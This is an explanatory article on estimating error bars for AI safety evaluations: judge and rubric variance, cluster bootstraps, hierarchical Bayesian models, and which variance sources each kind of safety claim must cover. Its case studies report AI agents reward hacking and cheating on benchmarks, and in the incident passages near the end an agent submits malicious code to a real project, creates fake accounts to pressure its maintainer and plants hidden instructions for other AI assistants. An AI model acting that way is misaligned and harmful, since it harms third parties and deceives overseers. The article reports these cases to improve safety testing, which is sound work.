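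Crossing two factors lets the evaluator separate their effects. If one judge grades the first 20 families and another grades the rest, a difference in harm rates could come from the judges or from the families. Having both judges grade every family rules out the families as the explanation. It also lets the evaluator measure interactions, the variance components that come from two factors acting together. The forecast divides the variance from the interaction between judges and families by the number of judge-family combinations, so adding judges or families reduces it.

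Some effects can be detected only by repeating measurements. If two judges grade an answer once each and disagree, the evaluator can't tell a lasting difference of opinion from a random slip. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly points out that one try per question isn't enough to distinguish a model's particular weakness on that question from bad luck.

Repetition can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), judges graded each answer three times, but the service relaying the requests initially returned a stored copy of an earlier reply for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

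### The hypothetical evaluation completed

The hypothetical evaluation introduced at the start has 40 template families, 10 prompts per family and 5 answers per prompt. Its 2,000 labels have a harm rate of 4% and a total variance of 0.0384. Suppose 0.004 of this variance is between families, 0.010 is between prompts in the same family, and 0.0244 is between answers to the same prompt.

An evaluator can estimate these components from mean squares. A mean square is the variance of the averages at one level, multiplied by the number of answers in each average. Its expected value contains the component for that level and all the components below it:

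- answers: σ²_answer = 0.0244
- prompts: σ²_answer + 5σ²_prompt = 0.0744
- families: σ²_answer + 5σ²_prompt + 50σ²_family = 0.2744

Subtracting each line from the next and dividing by 5 or 50 gives the components. The variance of the harm rate is then

Var = 0.004/40 + 0.010/400 + 0.0244/2,000 = 0.000137,

so the standard error is 1.17 percentage points, compared with 0.44 from the textbook formula. The clustered standard error gives practically the same result without splitting the variance, but it can't forecast what a different design would achieve.

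This figure treats the judge as fixed. The labels all come from one judge, so they already reflect its particular reactions to some families and prompts, but they contain no information about its overall strictness. Suppose a pilot with other judges finds that their harm rates for the same answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the judge is meant to represent that pool, the error bar must include this variance (0.015² = 0.000225), which raises the standard error to 1.90 points. Averaging three judges divides the new term by three and lowers the standard error to 1.46 points.

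The rubric works in the same way. If different authors' rubrics would produce harm rates with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error with one judge and one rubric is

√(0.000137 + 0.000225 + 0.0004) = 2.76 points.

The 2,000 answers are then about as informative as 50 independent answers under the textbook formula. A spread of 2 points is plausible, since rewording one judge's prompt in Zhang's study produced a standard deviation of 8.8 points for DeepSeek V3.

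### Where to spend the testing budget

We can use the same variance components to estimate the standard error other designs would have. The table gives these estimates in percentage points for three claims: one about this judge and rubric, one about any judge from the pool, and one about any judge and any rubric author.

| Design | Answers | Same judge and rubric | Any judge | Any judge and rubric author |
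|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 40 families, 10 prompts, 5 answers | 2,000 | 1.17 | 1.90 | 2.76 |
| 10 answers per prompt | 4,000 | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.75 |
| 20 prompts per family | 4,000 | 1.09 | 1.85 | 2.73 |
| 80 families of 5 prompts | 2,000 | 0.93 | 1.77 | 2.67 |
| 80 families of 10 prompts | 4,000 | 0.83 | 1.71 | 2.63 |
| Original with three judges | 2,000 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 2.47 |
| Original with three judges and three rubrics | 2,000 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.86 |

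Doubling the number of prompts in the same families barely reduces the standard error. Even with unlimited prompts from those 40 families, it would stay above 1.00 points for the narrowest claim and above 2.69 for the broadest. Spreading the original 400 prompts over 80 families reduces it more than adding 400 prompts to the existing 40.

Cost matters too, because a new family takes more work than another variant of an old one. If c is the cost of adding one unit at each level, the standard formulas for the most efficient nested design are

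prompts per family = √[(c_family / c_prompt) × (σ²_prompt / σ²_family)]

answers per prompt = √[(c_prompt / c_answer) × (σ²_answer / σ²_prompt)].

If a family costs ten times as much as a prompt and a prompt ten times as much as an answer, both formulas give about five. For the cost of the original design, the evaluator could use 57 families with five prompts each and five answers per prompt. That would lower the standard error only from 1.17 to 1.11 points, so a moderately inefficient choice of prompts isn't a serious mistake.

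Ignoring variance from the judge is worse. Having three judges grade every answer triples the number of gradings, but rotating the judges from answer to answer, as Zhu and colleagues propose, would give nearly the same 1.46 points with the original number. An evaluator who wants to claim that answers are "harmful" by any competent judge's standard should therefore start by rotating judges.

### Variance components from a safety benchmark

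Messing estimated the variance components for AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by MLCommons, with which Messing is affiliated. Four models each answered 36 prompts, three from each of 12 hazard categories. Excluding three refusals left 141 prompt-answer pairs. Three judge models each graded every pair eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 gradings cost about $12.

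For individual labels, the largest component was the interaction between item and judge, at about 44% of the variance. The judges agreed on most items but disagreed about which borderline ones were safe. Much of this disagreement averages out over 141 items, so the interaction accounted for only 16.7% of the variance of the mean. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8%, because adding items doesn't average out a judge's overall strictness. The interaction between wording and judge contributed the 12.4% already mentioned.

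In the safety application, the naive standard error was 43% too small, so correcting it would mean multiplying it by about 1.75. The 95% intervals contained the true value 80% of the time with the naive error and 93% with the corrected one. In a separate application to ratings of political ideology, the naive 95% intervals contained it only 49% of the time. Using three wordings and three judges on the safety items would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of grading each item once. The full design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, would reduce it by only another 3% at 120 times the single-grading cost. With no increase in cost, the best design used fewer items and more judges, and its standard error was only 9% lower. Most of the improvement therefore comes from spending more, although grading costs so little that nine times the cost is still affordable.

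The best use of the money also depends on which factors are treated as fixed. When Messing treats the judges as fixed, which excludes their overall strictness from the variance, doubling the number of items is the most useful change and would reduce the variance by 38.7%. If the judges are treated as random, doubling the items does not reduce the largest component of the variance.

The study's error bars are probably too narrow. The 141 items share 36 prompts, so four models' answers to one unusually provocative prompt count as separate items. The statistical model has terms for items and hazard categories, but none for the shared prompt. A language model wrote the alternative wordings, which may be more alike than wordings chosen by different researchers, so Messing treats the estimated effect of wording as a lower bound. The result is also an average over four tested models, so the variance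 components for any one of them could differ.

A pilot can be much smaller than this. For rough guidance, Messing recommends at least 30 items, two wordings and three repetitions, or about 180 gradings for less than a dollar. Usable estimates of the components require three wordings and five repetitions, and near-correct intervals also require at least two judges on some of the items. In simulations where the model's assumptions held, the forecast identified the most useful design change 98% of the time. It was little better than guessing when two changes were about equally useful, though the choice hardly matters in that case.

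A pilot from another model can help developers plan a test, but it shouldn't supply the error bar for the test's result. In simulations, predictions of error based on one model's variance components were off by 55 to 154% when applied to a much noisier or less noisy model, but the recommended change was wrong only 9 to 13% of the time.

### Error bars for comparisons

A claim that a model's harm rate is below 5% depends on how strict the judge is. If the claim is only that one model is safer than another, and the same judges grade both, their overall strictness cancels. The interaction between model and judge still adds error, as when a judge is unusually lenient towards one model's writing style.

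Anand measured this on chat benchmarks, using 42 combinations of model and prompt set-up ("systems"), nine judges and about 350,000 judgements on a scale from 0 to 5. For each system, with n_i items, n_j judges and n_r repetitions, the error variance that matters for a comparison is

σ²_δ = σ²_si / n_i + σ²_sj / n_j + σ²_sij / (n_i n_j) + σ²_e / (n_i n_j n_r),

where s stands for the system, i for the item and j for the judge. The smallest difference between two systems that would be significant is about 1.96√(2σ²_δ). With one judge, the term σ²_sj stays the same however many items there are. Even with unlimited items, two systems would have to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the benchmark, while the median improvement that Anand found in published papers was 0.28 points.

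Adding a second judge can therefore improve reliability far more than adding questions. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of general requests, one judge would need to grade 153 items per system to match the reliability of two judges grading 30 items each, a total of 60 gradings.

When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each separately, the interaction between system and judge almost disappeared, so one judge was enough. But an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was shown first than when it was shown second. Evaluators can cancel this bias by showing every pair in both orders. These results come from tests of answer quality, and nobody has shown that the interaction is as large, or as easy to remove, when judges decide whether an answer is harmful.

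### How far to trust the components

The variance between judges is hard to estimate from only a few of them. If three judges' harm rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% interval for the standard deviation across the pool they were drawn from runs from 0.8 to 9.4 points, assuming the rates are normally distributed. With ten judges, it would run from 1.0 to 2.7. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 points, three judges will show one below 0.5 by chance about one time in ten, and the evaluator will report an error bar that is too narrow. Messing found that intervals based on about three levels of a factor, such as three judges, often contained the true value only 80 to 90% of the time, and recommends correcting this with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model.

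The formula also assumes that the judges are a random sample from some population, but in practice researchers pick a few well-known models, and the result depends on which ones. With three closed frontier models as judges, Messing's item-by-judge component was 60.6% of the total variance, but with three open models it was 28.3%. Anand calculated the highest reliability a single judge could reach on MT-Bench with unlimited items, where 1 means that the scores reflect only real differences between systems. It was 0.60 for a pool of nine judges and 0.80 after removing three that Anand had included to test the method, one of them deliberately weak. A report that includes a judge component should therefore state which judges were eligible instead of referring to "judges in general".

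The error bar for a claim about a fixed panel of judges doesn't need a judge component. AILuminate's official grades, for example, come from a fixed set of evaluator models. In the hypothetical evaluation, the standard error for the average of a fixed panel of three would be 1.17 points rather than 1.46.

Rare outcomes cause another problem because the calculations above use a linear model, which treats a change from 1% to 4% like one from 50% to 53%. On the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), which statisticians generally prefer for yes-or-no data, the first change is about as large as one from 50% to 80%. When Messing refitted the safety data on that scale, the item-by-judge share remained the largest component but rose from 44% to 87%. A share of variance evidently can't be carried over from one scale, or one base rate, to another.

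The choice of scale also affects the interval. With a standard error of 2.76 points, the linear interval for the hypothetical harm rate runs from −1.4% to 9.4%, although a negative rate is impossible. Converting the standard error to log-odds gives an interval from 1.0% to 14.6%. The upper limit matters most for a safety decision, and the linear formula puts it more than five points lower. When harm rates are this low, evaluators should use the linear components to plan the test and a model suited to binary data to report the result.

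None of these adjustments corrects a bias that all the judges share, so the correction from human labels is still necessary. Arawjo shows this with a case in which researchers combine several judges, validate them on separate data and find "substantial agreement" with people, but still get a highly significant false result.

### Bootstraps over clusters

A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole families, doesn't need the linear model. In the hypothetical evaluation, it would give a standard error of about 1.16 points, practically the same as the formula gives.

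*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) goes further and proposes that tests of agents that operate computers resample scenarios, then the settings within each scenario, then individual runs. It warns that resampling only the runs dramatically understates the uncertainty.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* notes that this hierarchical bootstrap is more conservative than the cluster version. The family averages already vary partly because of the particular prompts and answers they contain, so resampling those as well counts some of that variation twice. In the hypothetical evaluation, the hierarchical version would give a standard error of about 1.33 points instead of 1.17. The wider error bar does little harm, but it isn't needed when there are plenty of families.

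Neither version can account for a factor that the test did not vary. A bootstrap over one judge always draws the same judge, so its estimate of the variance between judges is zero. With three judges, it can draw only ten different combinations, and the estimated variance is on average a third too small.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates all the levels together and includes the uncertainty about the components themselves. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Applied to template families, a simple version would be

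y_f ~ Binomial(n_f, p_f)

logit(p_f) = μ + u_f, with u_f ~ Normal(0, σ_family).

Here y_f is the number of harmful answers among the n_f answers in family f, and logit(p_f) is the log-odds of that family's harm rate. The evaluator can add similar terms for prompts, judges and rubrics, and must choose a prior distribution for μ and for each σ.

The model estimates each family's harm rate partly from its own answers and partly from the other families, which statisticians call partial pooling. With the variance components above, a family with 10 harmful answers out of 50 would get an estimate of about 16%, because the overall rate of 4% pulls it down from 20%. A family with only one prompt and one harmful answer out of five has the same raw rate, but its estimate would be about 7%. This helps keep families with little data from producing extreme estimates by chance alone.

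The output is a probability distribution for the harm rate, so an evaluator can report the probability that the rate exceeds a limit. Luettgau and colleagues argue that this is more useful than a single number when a model scores close to a safety threshold, such as 24.9% or 25.1% against a threshold of 25%. They particularly recommend the approach for expensive agent tests that produce fewer than 20 results per evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software works with logs from Inspect, the institute's testing framework.

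*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares these models with naive intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On a benchmark for agents, the cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. The Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability helps in small tests, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior would keep them steady even if the prior were wrong.

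Priors matter most for factors with few levels, where the data provide little information about the spread. In one example, *HiBayES* estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. These results are 1.8 apart in log-odds, but the prior gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between such domains is below 0.2. The prior hardly affects the two accuracy estimates, because each domain has more than a thousand questions. But it pulls the estimated spread towards zero, and a claim about new domains would depend on that spread. An evaluator with three judges has the same problem, and should show how the interval changes under wider priors.

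*HiBayES* also suggests that two models perform equivalently if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. That rule is unreliable because a model tested on only a few prompts has an interval so wide that it could contain almost any other model's. To support a claim of equal safety, the evaluator should calculate the interval for the difference between the models and check that it excludes any difference large enough to matter.

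Bayesian models can also help when nobody recorded which prompts are related. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn and Gray) groups prompts by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, and estimates performance with a hierarchical model. This reduced the average error by 4 to 73% on benchmarks of resistance to adversarial prompts.

Generalizability theory can be combined with Bayesian estimation. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calculates its reliability coefficients from the whole posterior distribution of the variance components rather than from single estimates, so the forecast reflects the uncertainty about each component. This is probably the best approach when a test has only a few judges and a few rubrics.

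For a large, balanced test with one fixed judge, the clustered standard error is enough and much easier to check. If the claim extends to other judges but the test used only one, even a Bayesian model's estimate of the judge spread comes entirely from its prior. The evaluator can still report the standard error under several assumed spreads. In the hypothetical evaluation with a fixed rubric, a judge spread of 1 point gives a standard error of 1.54 points, and a spread of 3 points gives 3.22.

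## Which sources each kind of safety claim must model

The same test results can support several claims, and each claim needs its own error bar. In the hypothetical evaluation, the standard error was 1.17 points for a claim about one judge and one rubric, and 2.76 points for a claim about similar judges and rubrics. For each claim, an evaluator has to state the estimand and then decide which factors the error bar must cover, which to hold fixed and disclose, and which cancel in a comparison.

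### The model scored this on this test

The narrowest claim describes answers that already exist, such as the share of 2,000 stored answers that one judge flagged. That share is counted directly, so it needs no error bar. A claim that the model would get about the same score in a rerun covers new answers, so its error bar has to include generation variance and grader noise. The prompts, the model's weights, the judge and the rubric can all stay fixed.

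Even a simple count needs a clear unit. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts. Earlier audits had found it in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful attempts. The 0.3% figure has a different denominator from the other two, so comparing it with them gives little evidence about whether cheating became more common. In the new audit, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of all attempts were passes by cheating.

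The audit ran each of 22 models once on each of 23 tasks under each of three versions of the instructions, for 1,518 attempts in total. That is enough to record what happened, but not to show how often a particular model would cheat on a particular task if it repeated the task many times.

### Model A is safer than model B

A comparison estimates the difference between two models' harm rates on requests like those in the test. If both models answer the same prompts, the difficulty they share largely cancels, but the error bar must still cover requests that are unusually hard for one model and the random variation in both models' responses. It doesn't need to cover variation between training runs, because the comparison treats both models' weights as fixed.

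A judge's strictness also cancels when two models are compared, but a bias toward one model's style does not. Suppose a judge tends to pass harmful answers that open with an apology, and only model A apologises. If both models have a true harm rate of 10% and the judge misses four in ten of A's harmful answers, A will appear to have a harm rate of 6%. The error bar must therefore include the interaction between judge and model, which takes at least two judges to estimate. If all the judges share the bias, only human labels will reveal it.

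Cancellation also preserves the order of two models better than the size of the gap between them. Suppose the true harm rates are 4% and 8%, and a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones from either model. The measured rates will be 8.4% and 11.8%. The safer model still has the lower rate, but that rate is now about 71% of the other model's instead of half.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, supports many such comparisons. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies a task's checks while violating its intent. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Scores range from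 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and no plausible margin of error would reverse the order of those two models.

Models with similar scores are harder to tell apart. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. If both scores had a standard error of about 1.7 points, as Opus's interval suggests, and their errors were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from −0.8 to 8.6 points. Neon's standard error is probably larger because its rate is higher, but comparing the models scenario by scenario could narrow the interval.

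The test samples both scenarios and answers, so it covers the first two sources that a comparison needs. An interval for new scenarios must come from resampling scenarios or environments, not just repeats. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but it publishes results for each environment, so outsiders could cluster by environment, though 11 clusters are few. A model's overall score doesn't show whether the grader favours that model's style. The score also doesn't represent deployment, because Gray Swan's own researchers wrote the scenarios.

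Software can sometimes replace the grader. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that human inspection and judge models can both be unreliable at detecting reward hacking, and plants loopholes whose use software can detect. This removes most of the judge's preferences from the comparison, but a model could still cheat in a way the researchers didn't plan for.

The rubric can also affect two models differently. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to show its ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When the instructions defined "your own ability" as the model's knowledge and reasoning, it used the engine in none of five attempts. The change is far too large to be chance, though it comes from a single task. Whether the first 20 attempts were cheating depends on whether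 tools count as part of a model's ability. A model trained to use tools may interpret the instruction differently from one that wasn't, so a fair comparison needs to include the definition in both models' instructions.

A model's recognition that it is being tested doesn't cancel out either. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack inserts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

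With 100 independent scenarios, the standard errors would be at most 4.7 points for Astra and 2.6 for Sol, even if every run of a scenario had the same outcome, so the choice of scenarios can hardly explain the gap. But in 89% of Astra's runs, compared with 24% of Sol's, the model's reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. Some of the gap may therefore come from how often each model treated the situation as unreal.

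### This training method reduces harm

For a training method, the estimand is the average change in harm rate from training a model with the method instead of without it. The error bar must therefore include variation across prompts, answers and new training runs. In the earlier example with three runs, including the variation between runs made the error bar more than four times as wide.

Bias in the judge is a bigger problem when comparing training methods than in other comparisons, because a training method can change the style of every model it produces. If the method teaches models to add disclaimers, and the judge rates answers with disclaimers as safer, every training run will show the same false improvement, so repeating the training won't reveal the mistake. People need to label some answers from models trained with and without the method.

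Training can also make models better at recognising tests. In the simulated scenarios, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and the later Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently attribute the decline to better alignment. The comparison is also weak evidence for any particular training method, because it involves one finished version of each model and Anthropic may have changed many things between them.

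A new instruction is easier to test than a new training method because the weights stay the same. In the Cybench audit, stricter instructions lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The training run can be a fixed factor in such a test, but a claim that these instructions reduce cheating in models generally must treat the models as a sample. Kouremetis found that an instruction increased cheating in four of the 22 models.

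### The harm rate in use is about x

The quantity to estimate is the share of answers to real users that will be harmful over a stated period. This is a single rate, so errors don't cancel as they can when one rate is subtracted from another. The evaluator has to sample real requests or rely on an assumption that links the test to them, and allow for drift from week to week. The evaluator also has to use human labels to correct the estimate for grader error, and include the uncertainty of that correction. The evaluator can treat the model's weights and the published definition of harm as fixed until the developer changes them.

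The tested system also has to match the one people use. In its simulations, the UK AI Security Institute turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure what the models would attempt without them. The results are useful for that purpose, but they would probably overstate the rate of attacks by a product with those safeguards.

Even with complete logs, a developer depends on its detector to find incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models broke into outside systems during tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. It later found transcripts that the search had missed, one of which contained a fourth incident. A wider search then covered about 481 million transcripts. Its first stage looked for signs of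 internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four known incidents again is a useful check on the search's sensitivity, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. The check may also overstate sensitivity, because the search's designers already knew what those incidents looked like. A two-stage search can miss incidents at either stage, so if each stage catches 90% of the incidents that reach it, the whole search catches 81%. These transcripts came mainly from tests and training, so even a perfect count would not give the harm rate among customers.

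### The rate or capability is below a threshold

To claim that a harm rate is below a threshold, an evaluator needs an upper bound under that threshold. This can take far fewer prompts than comparing two models. For a threshold of 1%, 299 independent prompts without a failure are enough. Kaur calculates that detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model, and that 520 prompts per model give only 22.6% power. This calculation treats the two models' results as independent. If both models answered the same prompts, and every prompt that caused the safer model to fail also caused the other to fail, about 1,230 prompts would be enough.

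The bound applies only to the methods the testers used. In the simulated scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, it mainly cited practical barriers, so an easier environment might raise its rate. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that the attack was out of scope or harmful. Opus 4.8, which had a rate of 8%, often ran out of room for its working record, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that longer tests could have produced higher rates.

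For a capability, the estimand is usually the best performance a determined user could get from the model. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50% and a model scores 40%, with an upper limit of 46%. If better tools and prompts would raise its score by a third, a skilled user could reach 53%. Poor testing lowers every score, so averaging more runs doesn't correct this. Testers can check their methods on a model known to have the capability. Kaur points out that this check will overstate how good the methods are if the model under test behaves differently once it infers that it is being tested.

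Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 makes a threshold claim about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon (CB-1). It also judges that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one (CB-2). In the executive summary, Anthropic describes holding this judgement "with some uncertainty" but gives no interval. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card for the later version 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

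No single harm rate corresponds to CB-2, so the usual error bar can support only part of the judgement. A reader would have to check the underlying tests for the number of independent tasks, the variation between attempts and graders, and the tools and time the testers had. According to the summary, METR, an outside testing organisation, reached findings consistent with Anthropic's on a different risk, the automation of AI research. Outside testing is a partial check on the first team's effort, since a second team may know methods the first missed.

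The threshold is part of the rubric, and it can change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. Two cards that both place a model below the threshold may therefore make different claims. The report also argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Sampling prompts cannot replace such arguments about whether the tests can be trusted.

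### The model can do this harmful thing

One verified failure is enough to prove that a model can do something harmful. The claim is only that the probability of the harmful behaviour is above zero for some request, so it doesn't generalise over prompts, answers or users, and needs no error bar. The evaluator has to preserve the conditions under which the failure occurred and verify that it happened.

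In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

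This one run shows that Mythos 5 can attempt a supply-chain attack on a real person without being told to, but not whether such an attack would succeed or how often Mythos 5 would try one in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The exact 95% interval is 10% to 36%, but it assumes the runs were independent and applies only to reruns of one challenge under permissive conditions.

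The grader matters most for such a claim, because a single false alarm would invalidate it. But people can examine one case much more thoroughly than thousands. Here, researchers at the institute and Anthropic read the unredacted transcripts, and the institute is sharing them with METR for an independent review. Kaur expresses the value of a reproduced failure as 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure would report a failure even if the model were incapable of it. If ε is 1%, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 100. A clean result hardly changes those odds if even a model capable of the failure very rarely produces it.

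A safety claim should state the conditions under which it was tested. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in simulation, editing the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on. They added 16 pieces of information pointing to a real maintainer outside the test, and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The interval for that rate, 2.5% to 31%, is too wide for a precise estimate, but a single attack is enough to show that an explicit prohibition in the summary doesn't always stop the model. The institute notes that such instructions would more often appear in the system or user message, where they might work better.

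An attack on a target the model thinks is simulated can still be evidence about real life, because in the original incident Mythos 5 described real people as simulated while it was attacking them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. A possibility finding can also change a broader assessment. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents.

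In its analysis, the institute varies the scenarios, the information given and the model, and measures how often models recognise that they are being tested. It doesn't claim that the results extend beyond cybersecurity challenges, and it gives no harm rate for deployment. It would need both to support a claim about how often harm occurs in deployment, but not to show that harm is possible.

### The six claims in one table

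"Sample" means that the error bar must cover the source, and "fix" means that the evaluator may hold it constant and disclose it.

| Claim | Prompts | Answers | Training runs | Grader | Rubric | Deployment population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model scored this on this test | Fix | Fix for a record, sample for a rerun | Fix | Fix, but include noise for a rerun | Fix | Not needed |
| Model A is safer than model B | Sample; shared difficulty cancels | Sample for both models | Fix | Strictness cancels; sample preferences for either model | Fix definition and threshold, sample wording | Needed if the claim is "safer in use" |
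| This training method reduces harm | Sample; shared difficulty cancels | Sample | Sample | Strictness cancels; check for preferences with human labels | Fix definition and threshold, sample wording | Needed if the claim is "in use" |
| The harm rate in use is about x | Sample from real requests | Sample | Fix | Sample noise, correct for error | Fix definition and threshold, sample wording | Sample, including drift |
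| The rate or capability is below a threshold | Sample, including the strongest methods | Sample enough tries | Fix | Correct for missed harm | Fix before the test | Match users' skill, tools and effort |
| The model can do this harmful thing | One is enough | One is enough | Fix | Verify the case | Fix | Not needed |

The "fix" entries for training runs change to "sample" if the developer retrains the model and relies on the old results.

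### What evaluators report

Readers can't check any of these entries without knowing what the evaluator counted. Kaur's preliminary review covered nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025. The disclosures reported both the exact numerator and denominator of a yes-or-no harm rate for only one endpoint. The review doesn't cover 2026 system cards, so it can't show whether reporting has since improved.

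The missing numbers matter because readers can't judge a rate's precision without them. A harm rate of 2% could mean one harmful answer in 50, with an exact 95% interval from 0.05% to 10.6%, or 200 in 10,000, with an interval from about 1.7% to 2.3%. The choice of unit can change the impression even more. In figures from Gray Swan's public red-teaming competitions, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts broke a model's safeguards, but 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) succeeded at least once. The participant rate is more relevant to how likely a determined attacker is to succeed.

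Kaur proposes a template that developers would fill in for each model and category of harm before citing a clean result. They would report the trial unit, the number of trials and failures in that unit, the number of answers per prompt, the correlation within clusters and an upper bound that allows for that correlation. They would also report how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, and what claim the results support. Developers already have most of this information, but they would need a further experiment to measure the success rate against an unsafe model.

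The US government is developing broader guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a draft called NIST AI 800-2, released in January 2026 and open for comment until the end of March. Its voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, quotes several of the draft's practices. The draft names two sources of variation that add together, the sampling of a model's answers and the hypothetical sampling of test items. These are the first two columns of the table. It warns that the analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format or the task environment, which can cause random or systematic variation. It advises evaluators to consider reporting results for each item as well as overall,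 to qualify their claims, and, as an emerging practice, to release transcripts.

The Princeton researchers support these practices but want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. Table entries in the draft treat the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their study of 14 models, the researchers ran each task five times. Repeated runs show whether an agent always fails on the same tasks, but estimating an average harm rate over many prompts doesn't require them, so the requirement should depend on the claim.

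Item-level results and transcripts would help outsiders model most of the sources of variance in the table. Outsiders could cluster related prompts, compare two models on each prompt, and have other graders score the same answers. They still couldn't estimate variation between training runs or learn how the model behaves on requests that no one tested.

Two sentences would adequately report the narrowest general claim from the hypothetical evaluation: "One judge model flagged 80 of 2,000 answers to 400 requests from 40 template families, a harm rate of 4% with a family-clustered standard error of 1.17 percentage points. The estimate applies to new families of the same kind, scored by this judge with this rubric, and does not describe deployment."

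### Three objections

The first objection is that few evaluators could afford the many prompts, judges, rubrics and training runs needed to sample every source. The best reply is that no claim in the table requires sampling every source. A claim about a released model doesn't need new training runs, clustering the existing results needs no new data, and rotating judges doesn't increase the number of gradings.

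This reply is weaker for the most important claims. Developers can't test a method for training frontier models in ten full training runs, and evaluating agents on tasks costs far more than evaluating short answers. Measuring rare harms also requires many human labels. Developers can limit their claims to what they tested, but a release decision still depends on what will happen in use. Reporting the error bar under several assumed sizes for an unsampled source shows how much that source could matter, but doesn't establish its actual size.

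Another objection is that judges and rubric authors are not random samples, so a variance component for them has no clear meaning. An evaluator can still name the judges and describe the spread among them. If three judges find harm rates of 2%, 4% and 6%, a reader learns more from those three numbers than from one judge's 4% with a narrow error bar.

The named judges are still not a random sample. If they share mistakes, the spread of their scores will be too small, and a 95% interval based on those scores isn't guaranteed to contain the true value 95% of the time. Evaluators should therefore say that the interval covers only the alternatives they tried, and publish separate results for rubrics that define harm differently.

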